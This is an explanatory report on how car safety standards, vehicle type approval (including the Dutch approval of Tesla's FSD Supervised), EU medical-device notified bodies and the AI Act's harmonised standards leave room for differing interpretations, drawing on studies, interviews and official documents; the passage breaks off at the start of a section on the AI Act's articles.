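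Wu and colleagues used the analyses to test nine AI models. In one case, a fault occurs in a car slowing down in a city at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought nearly all drivers could still avoid a collision, so they rated controllability C1, which gave ASIL B. One model gave the same severity and exposure ratings as the engineers but rated controllability C3, and that difference alone raised the result to ASIL D. The most accurate model matched the engineers' ASIL in 53% of cases, and controllability was a frequent source of error. Newer versions have since replaced several of the nine models.

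Simulation might reduce the variation. In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) switch off an emergency braking system in a vehicle simulator and calculate the time left before a crash and the difference in speed between the vehicles. They then use tables to convert the results into severity and controllability classes. Two teams that use the same scenario and tables should get the same classes. But the teams still have to choose the scenario, and the pod groups differed over that kind of assumption.

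### What newer guidance has changed

The engineering association SAE International has published more detailed guidance, J2980, since 2015. The current 60-page edition, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), gives a method for determining ASILs, with example results. It covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion, such as steering and propulsion. The SAE committee prioritized these because they tend to receive the highest ASILs.

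Khastgir and colleagues found the 2015 edition too limited to solve the problem. It had one table linking severity to speed and type of collision and, in their view, gave no guidance on exposure or controllability. In its 2018 revision, SAE International still tied the guidance to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. Neither limit appears in the scope of the 2023 edition. Firms that share worked examples have a common starting point for steering or propulsion faults, but the guidance does not cover hazards such as a fire caused by faulty electronics.

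ISO 26262 itself has changed less in this respect. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) lists the main changes in the second edition, including requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, guidance for semiconductors and more detailed objectives. The list contains no new method for rating hazards, so the workshop's findings did not become obsolete when the second edition replaced the 2011 edition.

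In *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2025), head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, reports that firms still vary in how they understand and apply the standard after nearly 20 years of experience with it. He also sees "tick box" attitudes and people who use the term "ASIL" without proper context. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the workshop results.

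A third edition is being drafted. It will rename Part 3, which contains the rating method, from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page. The British standards body BSI is taking comments on the draft until 7 December 2026, and Ward expects publication in late 2027.

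## How do carmakers and approval authorities apply the rules for automated driving?

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driving system can cause a crash while every part works as designed. A camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun, although neither the camera nor the software is faulty. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 cover such cases. Developers who follow them must analyse and document a great deal, but they decide how much evidence is enough and how much risk may remain. A national approval authority then judges the vehicle under type-approval law.

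### What the standards leave to the developer

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that lead to dangerous behaviour, and for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. They repeat design, verification and validation as they find them. The developer sets its own criterion for how much remaining risk is acceptable. One firm could require its system to crash no more often than the average driver. Another could require it to match a sober, attentive driver, which is harder because the average includes drunk and distracted people.

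ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) count 49 mandatory requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. A developer must turn a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into criteria it can test, check whether its training and test data could make the system unsafe, and assemble an argument that the system meets its safety requirements.

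Suppose a firm's camera software misses the pedestrian in 5% of test images, and the car takes four images before it must start braking. If the misses are independent, the software misses a pedestrian in all four images about once in 160,000 encounters (0.05⁴). But if it misses someone in dark clothes in the first image, it will probably miss them in the next three. In the worst case, it misses the same people in every image, or one pedestrian in 20. The developer can therefore claim very different failure rates from the same test data, depending on whether it assumes the misses are independent, and the assessor has to notice that assumption.

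Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite earlier research that describes the same gap. Gauerhof and colleagues, who developed a safety argument for pedestrian detection in 2018, stressed that the industry had not agreed on how much evidence was sufficient. Zafar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ISO/PAS 8800 gave only high-level guidance, without specific activities for firms to carry out.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, is built around a safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test kilometres. The developer has to choose and defend such targets.

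### What engineers say about compliance

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 people about how carmakers and suppliers use ISO/PAS 8800. They then interviewed six others, mainly about aids they had designed for applying the standard. Eleven of the 18 worked in Sweden and four in Germany. Most were safety engineers or researchers, and those in the first round averaged 21 years in the industry.

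Some interviewees had read or heard of ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies mostly had no formal arrangements for conforming to it. Most interviewees knew the subject in general terms but had no practical experience of it, so the researchers began with a short presentation. No law requires firms to follow the specification. One interviewee also expected outsiders to find mistakes in it and ISO to correct them in a later version, so a firm that conforms now may have to redo some of the work.

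Because so few firms had applied the new specification, much of what the interviewees said about compliance concerned ISO 26262. An industry researcher complained of being expected to analyse every way software could fail, when software usually has millions of failure modes. The researcher said of ISO 26262 more generally that "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims" to comply. The researcher also said that a firm could not write a new safety case for each of thousands of software updates, but that auditors usually understood this and it was generally enough to show evidence "that you are doing some job".

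If that is right, the auditors are using interpretive latitude too, accepting less than the text seems to require because they consider the full requirement unreasonable. Two auditors could easily set different minimums, and nobody who reads only the certificate would know what either minimum was.

Two functional safety specialists described a less drastic shortcut, doing the safety work late. One said that programmers commonly write the software first and the systems group finishes the analyses afterwards, and called this "reprehensible". The other had seen teams put off writing requirements and documentation until the end. A late analysis can still be honest, but hazards are expensive to fix by then, so the firm has a reason to find few.

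The thesis cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers did not observe development or inspect compliance documents, and the remark about false claims of compliance comes from one person. They suspect that some interviewees held back, because many safety engineers argue for their firm's compliance as part of their job. If so, shortcuts are more common than the interviews suggest.

### How type approval crosses borders

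Many of the technical rules for type approval come from a United Nations treaty, the 1958 Agreement. Its member countries write common UN Regulations for vehicles and parts, and recognise one another's approvals.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) contains the text of the treaty's third revision. Under Article 1, an approval authority checks a type of vehicle, system or part and declares that it conforms to a UN Regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that each one it sells is identical to the approved type. Under Article 2, the authority is responsible for the whole approval, even if a technical service ran the tests.

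The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, or roughly 200 every working day.

Article 1 also calls for technical requirements that focus on performance wherever appropriate and do not restrict design. Engineers can therefore choose among designs, but authorities have to interpret the requirements. Under Article 3, the other countries that apply the Regulation must accept an approval without further tests or documents, so the first authority's interpretation takes effect in all of them.

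### When two authorities read a rule differently

A UN Regulation might require a driving system to warn an inattentive driver "in good time". Authority A could then approve a car that warns the driver after five seconds, even if authority B would have insisted on two. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres in five seconds and 72 metres in two. B must still allow the car onto its market, but the treaty gives it several ways to object.

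1. B can ask A for the information behind its decision, and A must send a copy (Article 5).
2. If B finds that the car does not meet the Regulation, it notifies A, which must see that the fault is put right and inform all the other countries (Article 4).
3. After considering the effect on safety, B may prohibit the sale and use of the car in its territory until then.
4. A has three months. It can extend this by up to three more if no other country that applies the Regulation objects. After that it must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily.
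5. If A replies that five seconds *is* in good time, the two countries have a dispute over interpretation, which they must settle by negotiation under a procedure in Schedule 6 of the treaty (Article 10).

Steps 2 to 4 suit a car that plainly breaks a rule, but they help much less when the authorities disagree about what the rule means, because A will deny that there is any fault to correct.

Under Article 10 of the 1958 Agreement, if countries cannot settle a dispute about the treaty itself by negotiation, either one can demand arbitration, and the arbitrator's decision binds both. Disputes about a UN Regulation go to the Schedule 6 negotiations instead of an outside arbitrator. Authorities consult one another, and they can take a question they cannot settle to the working groups of WP.29, the UN forum that develops vehicle regulations. Regulators have known about the problem since at least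 2007, when WP.29's *Resolving interpretation issues under the 1958 Agreement* recorded guidance for cases in which technical services interpret requirements differently.

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, addresses such differences more directly by requiring approval authorities to share their assessment methods. If A had had a similar duty, B could have learned of the five-second limit by reading A's method instead of working it out from a finished car. Knowing about a difference does not remove it, though. Regulation No. 155 also has an "Interpretation Document", and a proposal to amend that document has been on WP.29's agenda, so the regulators have kept working on a shared reading.

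### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows a member state to approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist yet, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The approval is an exception to automatic recognition and is valid at first only in the country that grants it.

RDW used this route in April 2026 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. The system accelerates, brakes, steers and changes lanes. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. RDW therefore classes it as driver assistance and holds the driver responsible. According to Electrek (2026), a trade site, Tesla's documentation covered more than 400 requirements under UN Regulation No. 171, which governs such systems, and the Article 39 exemptions. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows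 hands-free driving on motorways, already had an Article 39 approval.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after a debate in the Dutch parliament, describes the evidence for the approval. RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and completed over 1,000 test runs. It also drew on 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It compared data from test vehicles that had FSD Supervised to data from recent Teslas without it, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

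In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it called it "at least as safe". Both times it gave the strict and continuous monitoring of the driver as the reason. The two claims need different evidence, since a system exactly as safe as its rivals would support only the second.

RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". Fatal crashes are too rare for this record to be strong evidence about them. If, for illustration, ordinary cars had one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, an equally safe system would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million kilometres without one, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 79% chance. The record is better evidence about minor crashes, which happen more often, although how much better depends on what RDW counts as relevant.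 RDW has asked Tesla to report monthly instead of annually for the time being.

### Sweden's objection

Denmark gave the system provisional approval in June 2026. By October, seven EU countries besides the Netherlands had approved it, including Belgium and the Czech Republic. Germany's transport minister favours approval across the EU, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*

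By contrast, Sweden's transport administration, Trafikverket, proposed that Sweden vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla switched off the function that lets the car exceed speed limits. It made the proposal in a letter of 30 April that Reuters obtained, according to trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026). The function, called "Speed Offset", lets drivers set how far the system may go above the limit it has detected, according to B.T.'s *Svensk myndighed er skeptisk over for Teslas førersystem* (2026). Trafikverket's recommendation did not commit Sweden to a vote.

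This objection is mainly about policy, specifically whether an approved system should help its driver to speed. As reported, it does not depend on any disputed test result. A defender of the function could reply that the driver stays responsible and can speed in any car by pressing the pedal. Trafikverket could answer that a car that holds an illegal speed by itself makes speeding easier. More test kilometres, or measurements of how much faster people drive with the function, would not settle whether the law should allow it.

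The countries could reach different decisions because Article 39 lets each one decide for itself until the member states vote. An ordinary approval under a UN Regulation would have obliged Sweden to accept the system. The split between the Dutch and Danish authorities and Trafikverket is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than it would be if they had all applied one binding clause to the same file.

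RDW has since approved changes to Tesla's system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, including a cut in the permitted margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), a trade-press report of RDW's announcement on 3 November. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. The system can still exceed the limit, although Trafikverket had asked for Tesla to switch this function off.

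EU-wide approval needs a majority in a committee of the member states. The vote could take place on 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group that has criticised the system.

### A dispute over the evidence

Researchers consulted by Reuters, rather than Trafikverket, raised the separate question of whether Tesla's data show that the system is safe. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Claims Journal, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers examined studies that Tesla had sent to regulators across Europe. All seven said the European study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

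In that study, Tesla compared cars driven by its own professional drivers with the system on against cars driven by ordinary owners. If the professionals are better drivers, the system gets credit for their skill. The professionals had driven too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla used other measures, including hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and indicator use. The researchers considered hard braking a reasonable sign of danger, with limits, but honking and indicator use poor ones.

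RDW's own comparison was also between test vehicles with the system and Teslas without it. How much it shows about the system's effect depends heavily on whether RDW corrected for differences between the drivers. Outsiders would find this hard to check. RDW says it cannot always release details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information.

Reuters also read hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven countries, and found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch examination less intensive and had pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of its own evaluation. Dutch staff often replied in conciliatory language about "shared" objectives. Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles who read the exchanges raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the correspondence, but said that it assesses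 all manufacturers objectively and independently and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of assessment. The correspondence shows that Tesla had some influence over how RDW tested the system, but not that RDW reached the wrong verdict.

Regulators elsewhere are relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote, according to the same investigation. Eight national authorities have approved the system, but to the extent that the other seven relied on RDW's work, their approvals add little evidence that the system is safe, and any mistake in the Dutch analysis would also affect their decisions.

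## Do notified bodies apply medical device law in the same way?

A notified body, not a public authority, usually decides whether to approve a medical device above the lowest risk class. GÖG (2026), the Austrian public health institute that surveys these bodies for the Commission, counted 53 of them in February 2026. The Commission has stated in legislation that they do not all work alike, citing differences in competence and strictness in 2013, and mostly in price, speed and paperwork in 2026. This change does not mean the bodies now agree about evidence, because the 2026 regulation and its preamble deal only with procedure.

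### Joint assessments

Under the directives that governed medical devices from the 1990s, each member state designated and supervised its notified bodies by its own methods. The preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) attributes variations in the bodies' competence and "different degrees of stringency" to technical progress. The national authorities' methods of checking the bodies also differed, and were diverging further as the work became more complex. A lenient authority could therefore allow a notified body to be lenient, and devices certified by that body could be sold throughout the EU. The regulation followed the scandal over PIP breast implants, which the manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone.

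The regulation set out a common reading of the criteria for designation and brought outsiders into the procedure.

1. The national authority assesses the applicant, partly on the applicant's own premises. Representatives of two other member states and of the Commission take part.
2. Within 45 days of the visit, these representatives report where the applicant falls short and recommend what to do.
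3. The Commission and the authorities of all other member states have a month to read the documents and raise questions.
4. They may then make recommendations. The national authority must give reasons if it does not follow them, but it still makes the decision.

A designation lasted at most five years. The national authority had to inspect bodies with more than 100 clients at least once a year, and other bodies every 18 months. It also had to check some of their reviews of clinical evidence and watch their auditors at work.

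Joint assessments predate the two regulations of 2017, one on medical devices and one on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). The regulations kept them and set stricter requirements for notified bodies' staff and procedures. Designation under the old directives did not carry over, so existing bodies had to apply again. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), provided for a complete re-assessment by a joint team every fourth year.

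The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) reports that designating notified bodies for medical devices has taken 1,041 days on average, although the most recent successful applicant needed 745. The time spent on each stage varied widely. In one of the two slowest stages, the applicant and its national authority deal with the applicant's plan for correcting its faults. In the other, the authority reaches its decision. The joint team takes no part in either stage.

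Joint teams mostly found faults in the applicants' processes and resources, and the number of faults differed significantly between member states. Some authorities may have let applicants come forward before they were ready, or some teams may have looked harder, and the totals don't show which. The totals also provide little evidence about how notified bodies judge devices, because a body with well-qualified staff and good procedures can still accept a manufacturer's clinical data too easily.

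After a notified body is designated, its national authority supervises it without direct central oversight. According to the European Commission, these authorities follow different procedures and their monitoring produces different results, which makes the notified bodies' own work less uniform. Stakeholders often complained of this in the consultations. The Commission's pending revision of device law would involve joint teams in monitoring as well as designation. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, member states generally welcome closer oversight, but several worry about the cost and question how the teams would divide the work.

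### Quotations, timelines and re-certification

In May 2026 the European Commission adopted binding rules on how notified bodies run their procedures, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026). The preamble refers to "inconsistent and divergent interpretations" of the requirements for notified bodies in three areas.

| Practice | What the Commission found | What the bodies must now do |
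| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotations | Manufacturers could not get a reliable estimate of the total cost | Itemise the expected costs, possible extras and timeline, and give advance notice and reasons if the cost will rise by more than 10% |
| Timelines | Assessments took widely varying times, often without a clear rationale | Take at most 30 days to review the application and sign a contract, 120 to audit the quality system, 90 to assess the product and 20 to decide and issue the certificate |
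| Re-certification | Some bodies checked a few documents, while others nearly repeated the first assessment | Assess a set list of documents within 90 days, then decide within 20 |

The regulation applies from 25 February 2027. The rules on quotations and timelines do not cover procedures under contracts signed before then, and the rules on re-certification do not cover certificates that expire before 25 November 2027. Each notified body must publish an annual report on how long its assessments took and their median cost, with the first due by 30 April 2028. Manufacturers will then be able to compare bodies on price and speed, but not on how thoroughly they review files.

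The new limits add up to 170 days (30 + 120 + 20) if a notified body audits the quality system and assesses the product at the same time. Most certificates covering both have taken 13 to 24 months, and the European Commission attributes that time almost evenly to the manufacturer and the notified body. The notified body's share is therefore roughly 200 to 365 days, so even the faster cases would have to speed up. *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that notified bodies have raised concerns about whether they have the resources.

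The clock stops while a notified body waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or correct a fault. The body may stop it up to four times during the product assessment. Suppose the firm with the X-ray software has sent in a weak file, and after four rounds of questions the body still does not know whether the software works on patients lying down. The body cannot refuse the certificate merely because it has run out of time or interruptions, but the firm does not get the certificate by default either. The body must continue until it reaches a decision. It can refuse if the evidence is inadequate, but it has to make that judgement under time pressure and turn down a paying client. The limit might also do some good by making bodies ask all their important questions in the first round.

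### When procedure affects the evidence

Procedural divergence means differences in time, price and paperwork. Suppose one notified body charges the X-ray firm €60,000 and takes nine months, while another charges €120,000 and takes eighteen. The firm has good reason to complain, but patients may be equally safe with either. Divergence is substantive when the bodies accept different evidence, for example if one accepts X-rays from a single hospital and the other requires them from three.

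Most of what the 2026 regulation describes is procedural. Re-certification is less clearly so, because a body that reads fewer documents is less likely to find a problem. Suppose the X-ray software's certificate is due for renewal, and hospitals have meanwhile bought new detectors that produce sharper images. A body that rereads the original test report would see that all the test images came from old detectors, but one that reads only the list of software changes might miss this, because the software has not changed.

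From late 2027, every notified body will receive the same set of documents, including the changes to the device, the latest safety report and clinical evaluation, and a summary of changes to the risk evaluation. The body must check that the device has kept up with the state of the art, which may reveal the new detectors. It can request further information only if it is specific and needed to finish the assessment. The regulation therefore makes the bodies more consistent partly by stopping the thorough ones from repeating their first assessment. The European Commission gives no figures on how often these repeat assessments found anything, so it is hard to say whether patients will be worse off.

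### Do the bodies demand the same clinical evidence?

The clearest testimony that notified bodies differed in substance predates the 2017 regulations. National authorities and manufacturers reported major differences in how deeply and how well notified bodies evaluated clinical evidence, and in how they used unannounced inspections and product checks. Manufacturers might have exaggerated these differences, but notified bodies also acknowledged them and had no obvious reason to do so. The European Commission reports these findings from its 2012 impact assessment, which drew on evidence gathered between 2006 and 2012.

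The evaluation relies mainly on opinion for the years since. More manufacturers and other businesses disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more uniform under the new regulations. Of the 176 respondents who commented on fair competition, 112 said that inconsistencies in interpretation, practice or cost between member states and notified bodies made competition uneven. The Commission concedes that people with complaints are more likely to respond to a consultation, and a firm that calls its notified body inconsistent may simply have wanted a different decision.

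For certain high-risk devices, a notified body must submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent expert panel, which may issue an opinion on it. The panels received 77 submissions in 2024 but have issued only 31 opinions since they began. If a panel repeatedly found the same weakness in one body's assessments, that would be good evidence of substantive divergence, but the evaluation reports only the totals.

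### Certificates with conditions

A notified body that receives a promising device with thin evidence can refuse it, certify it, or certify it with conditions, such as restricting it to certain patients or requiring the manufacturer to run a further study after sale. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (2025) is one of the few attempts to count such decisions. It covered class IIb implants and devices in class III, the highest risk class, from August 2012 to May 2021. Of the 40 notified bodies surveyed, 13 replied.

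Only three of the 13 bodies had issued certificates with restrictions or limitations. The eleven that gave totals had issued about 2,600 certificates, about 1% of them with conditions, and had turned down 327 applications, roughly 11% of those they decided.

The researchers see very large differences in practice here, and suggest that bodies may be rejecting devices they could have approved with conditions. But some of the difference could be chance. If every certificate had a 1% chance of carrying conditions, a body that issued 50 would have a 61% chance of never attaching any (0.99⁵⁰), and one that issued 160 would have a 20% chance. One body issued about 1,000 of the certificates, so several of the others may have issued few. The bodies may also have handled different devices. A body that mostly certifies new versions of familiar hip joints will seldom need a condition designed for new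 technology.

The low response rate is a further problem. Of the 27 bodies that did not reply, 23 gave no reason, and the other four mentioned their workload, the number of surveys or a lack of expertise in the subject. All the certificates date from before the Medical Device Regulation applied, so the survey is best read as a baseline for later work.

One notified body described three of its conditional certificates in detail. Each was for a promising treatment that addressed an unmet need but had too little evidence at launch, and each required a further study. After those studies, the body cancelled one certificate, lifted the restrictions on another and had the third manufacturer continue its study. A body that never uses conditions would have had to either refuse all three devices at the outset or approve them all, including the one that later lost its certificate.

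EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, should make such comparisons much easier. It is meant to give the public access to all certificates, including any conditions attached to them, and the Commission set 28 May 2026 as the date from which notified bodies must use its certificate module. But even complete counts would not show whether the bodies had received comparable files. Only one piece of this evidence, a journalists' test with a fictitious hip implant, comes from giving several notified bodies the same case.

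### Which risk class does software belong in?

A device's class affects how much of the evidence a notified body reads. For class III devices and class IIb implants, the body assesses the technical file of each device. For most other devices in classes IIa and IIb, it assesses the files of only a representative sample, so it may certify a firm's range without reading every product's file.

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. For software that flags collapsed lungs, a manufacturer could argue for IIa because a radiologist reads every image. A cautious assessor could argue for IIb because a delayed diagnosis may put a patient in intensive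 care, and another could argue for III because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. They disagree about how far to follow the consequences of a mistake, much as the carmakers disagree about controllability.

Few figures show how often manufacturers and notified bodies disagree about classification. National authorities in nine countries reported 23 decisions in such disputes under the Medical Device Regulation. Under the old directives, 11 countries had reported 167 between 2014 and 2021. Some decisions under the new law favoured manufacturers and others favoured notified bodies. The European Commission warns against taking the lower number as a sign of greater legal certainty, since firms may avoid disputes because of the cost and delay. A voluntary procedure for authorities to settle borderline cases takes 347 days on average, by which time a small software company may have accepted the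 higher class or given up on the product.

### The notified bodies' side

Notified bodies blame much of the trouble on the files they receive. In a survey run by GÖG (2025), which all 51 notified bodies at the time answered, 71.2% said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate, and just over half said that more than three-quarters were. If they are right, some differences between assessments reflect the quality of the files rather than inconsistency between the bodies, because a poor file requires more time and more rounds of questions.

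However, each body judged for itself what counted as "incomplete". Where a clause is open to interpretation, a manufacturer can submit evidence it believes is sufficient and an assessor can reasonably find that something is missing. The survey does not show whether the gaps came from careless manufacturers or unclear requirements. Either way, if most files arrive with gaps, the outcome of an assessment depends heavily on which gaps the assessor is prepared to overlook.

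The reasons for refusing applications give some idea of where disagreements arise. Of 1,149 refusals, 54.9% were because the device fell outside the body's designation, 15.6% because the application was incomplete, and 12.9% because the manufacturer had wrongly classified the product or misjudged whether it was a medical device. These figures cover only decisions about whether to take on an application, so they don't show how strictly the bodies assessed the applications they accepted.

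Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, accepts that consistency is a problem but attributes it mainly to how the system is organised. About 50 experts from notified bodies contributed to *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), its response to the Commission's proposal. Team-NB proposes a new Medical Devices Coordination Office, inspired by the AI Act's governance, to manage timelines, common templates and exchanges between notified bodies. It also wants a standing expert panel that includes experienced notified body staff to make classification more consistent. These staff would have to stay out of cases that their own employer had assessed or would assess.

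Team-NB wants all assessment of evidence and judgements about conformity to remain "exclusively with NBs", so the office would have no say over whether evidence is good enough. A fair argument for this is that the body that examined the file knows it best and is responsible for the certificate. But the proposal would then reduce procedural divergence far more than substantive divergence. Two bodies could use the same template and ask for the same documents by the same date, yet still disagree about whether X-rays from one hospital are enough.

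### Common questions about AI

Notified bodies have made some progress towards a shared method for assessing AI devices. In 2024 their European association and its German counterpart, IG-NB, published a joint questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in medical devices*. It covers the life of a product, from its intended purpose and the firm's competence to data collection and labelling, model training and testing, and monitoring after sale. It treats software that has stopped learning before sale as certifiable, but software that keeps learning in use as generally not certifiable.

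A shared questionnaire makes it less likely that an assessor will forget to ask how patients were positioned for their X-rays, but it does not settle which answers are good enough. Two assessors can both ask the X-ray firm whether its test data represent its buyers' patients and still disagree about whether 2% of images from children is enough. The questionnaire is still useful in that case because it makes their records of the disagreement comparable.

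The Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, published joint guidance in June 2025 on how medical device law and the AI Act fit together. It treats the two laws as complementary and states that being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher class under device law. It also lets a manufacturer keep one set of technical documentation and one quality management system for both laws, which reduces duplicate paperwork. A notified body must still decide, for each AI requirement, how much of the evidence prepared for device law also counts for the AI Act, and two bodies could decide differently.

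### Published evidence for AI products on the market

Outsiders cannot read the files that notified bodies accepted, so researchers have looked instead at what manufacturers and hospitals have published. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked AI products for medical imaging and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had studies that went beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, for example by testing whether the product changed doctors' decisions or patients' health.

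Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues repeated the exercise with literature up to March 2023 and published the results in 2025. By then there were 173 products. In three years, the share with at least one peer-reviewed study had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence beyond accuracy had risen from 18% to 31%. About 59 products still had no peer-reviewed study.

Notified bodies may have seen unpublished evidence for those 59, since a manufacturer can run a careful study and show it only to its notified body. Manufacturers need not publish their results in a journal, and competitors could learn from them if they did. For class III devices and implants, manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but most imaging software is neither. The European Commission found that medical device manufacturers in general had published less than half of their reports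 and summaries of clinical investigations.

A published study is not proof of careful certification either. It may have appeared after the certificate, tested an older version of the software, or come from a hospital unlike those that now use it. The surveys therefore cannot show whether notified bodies apply the same threshold. If one product for detecting collapsed lungs has ten published studies and a rival has none, their notified bodies may have demanded very different evidence, or they may have seen equally good files from two manufacturers, only one of which chose to publish. The surveys do show that a hospital choosing between such products often has to take the certificate on trust.

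### Which law will apply to AI devices?

Notified bodies may have to learn two sets of AI rules in quick succession. During the negotiations over the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices entirely into device law, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. The Council wanted both laws to apply side by side, and its position prevailed. AI devices that need a notified body are therefore still high-risk under the Act. Under the political agreement, the Commission can also limit duplicate requirements, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

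The pending revision of device law could reverse this outcome. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. The Commission would then add AI requirements to the annexes of the two device regulations, taking the Act into account, as Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains. It could also adopt common specifications. Notified bodies would have one law to interpret instead of two. They would have less latitude if the Commission specified test methods and thresholds than if it kept words like "appropriate".

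The revision would also change Rule 11. A speaker at a conference reported by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs, said the aim was to match the class of software to its clinical risk, so that software with limited impact on patients is not classed too high. This could also remove some software from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because software that dropped to the lowest class would normally no longer need a notified body. A manufacturer's classification error would then matter more than it does now, because no notified body would be there to dispute it.

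Member states have not settled their position. According to the Council of the EU, by June 2026 several supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and some wanted changes to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026, and the full Parliament aims to vote early in 2027. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, said on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Several of those companies own notified bodies and would lose business if fewer devices needed one.

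## What do the AI Act and its harmonised standards leave open?

Notified bodies, authorities and firms that assess themselves will have to interpret the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and the sorting of emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The delay gives the standards committees, which have finished one standard so far, time to supply the detail that the Act leaves out.

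### The state of the standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

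EN 18286 carries a presumption of conformity because the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation itself to 14 October.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, so the presumption of conformity does not cover the software's accuracy.

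The European Commission might have saved time by accepting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but it said in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their overall objective and in what they mean by "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is roughly the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under ISO's definition, a firm could therefore record the loss of a big customer as a serious risk, even though nobody would be hurt.

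The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by October 2026. It refers developers of these models to a Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Open words in four articles

Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is on the Act's high-risk list, and its provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. Suppose a firm has built such software and wants to know what the Act requires.

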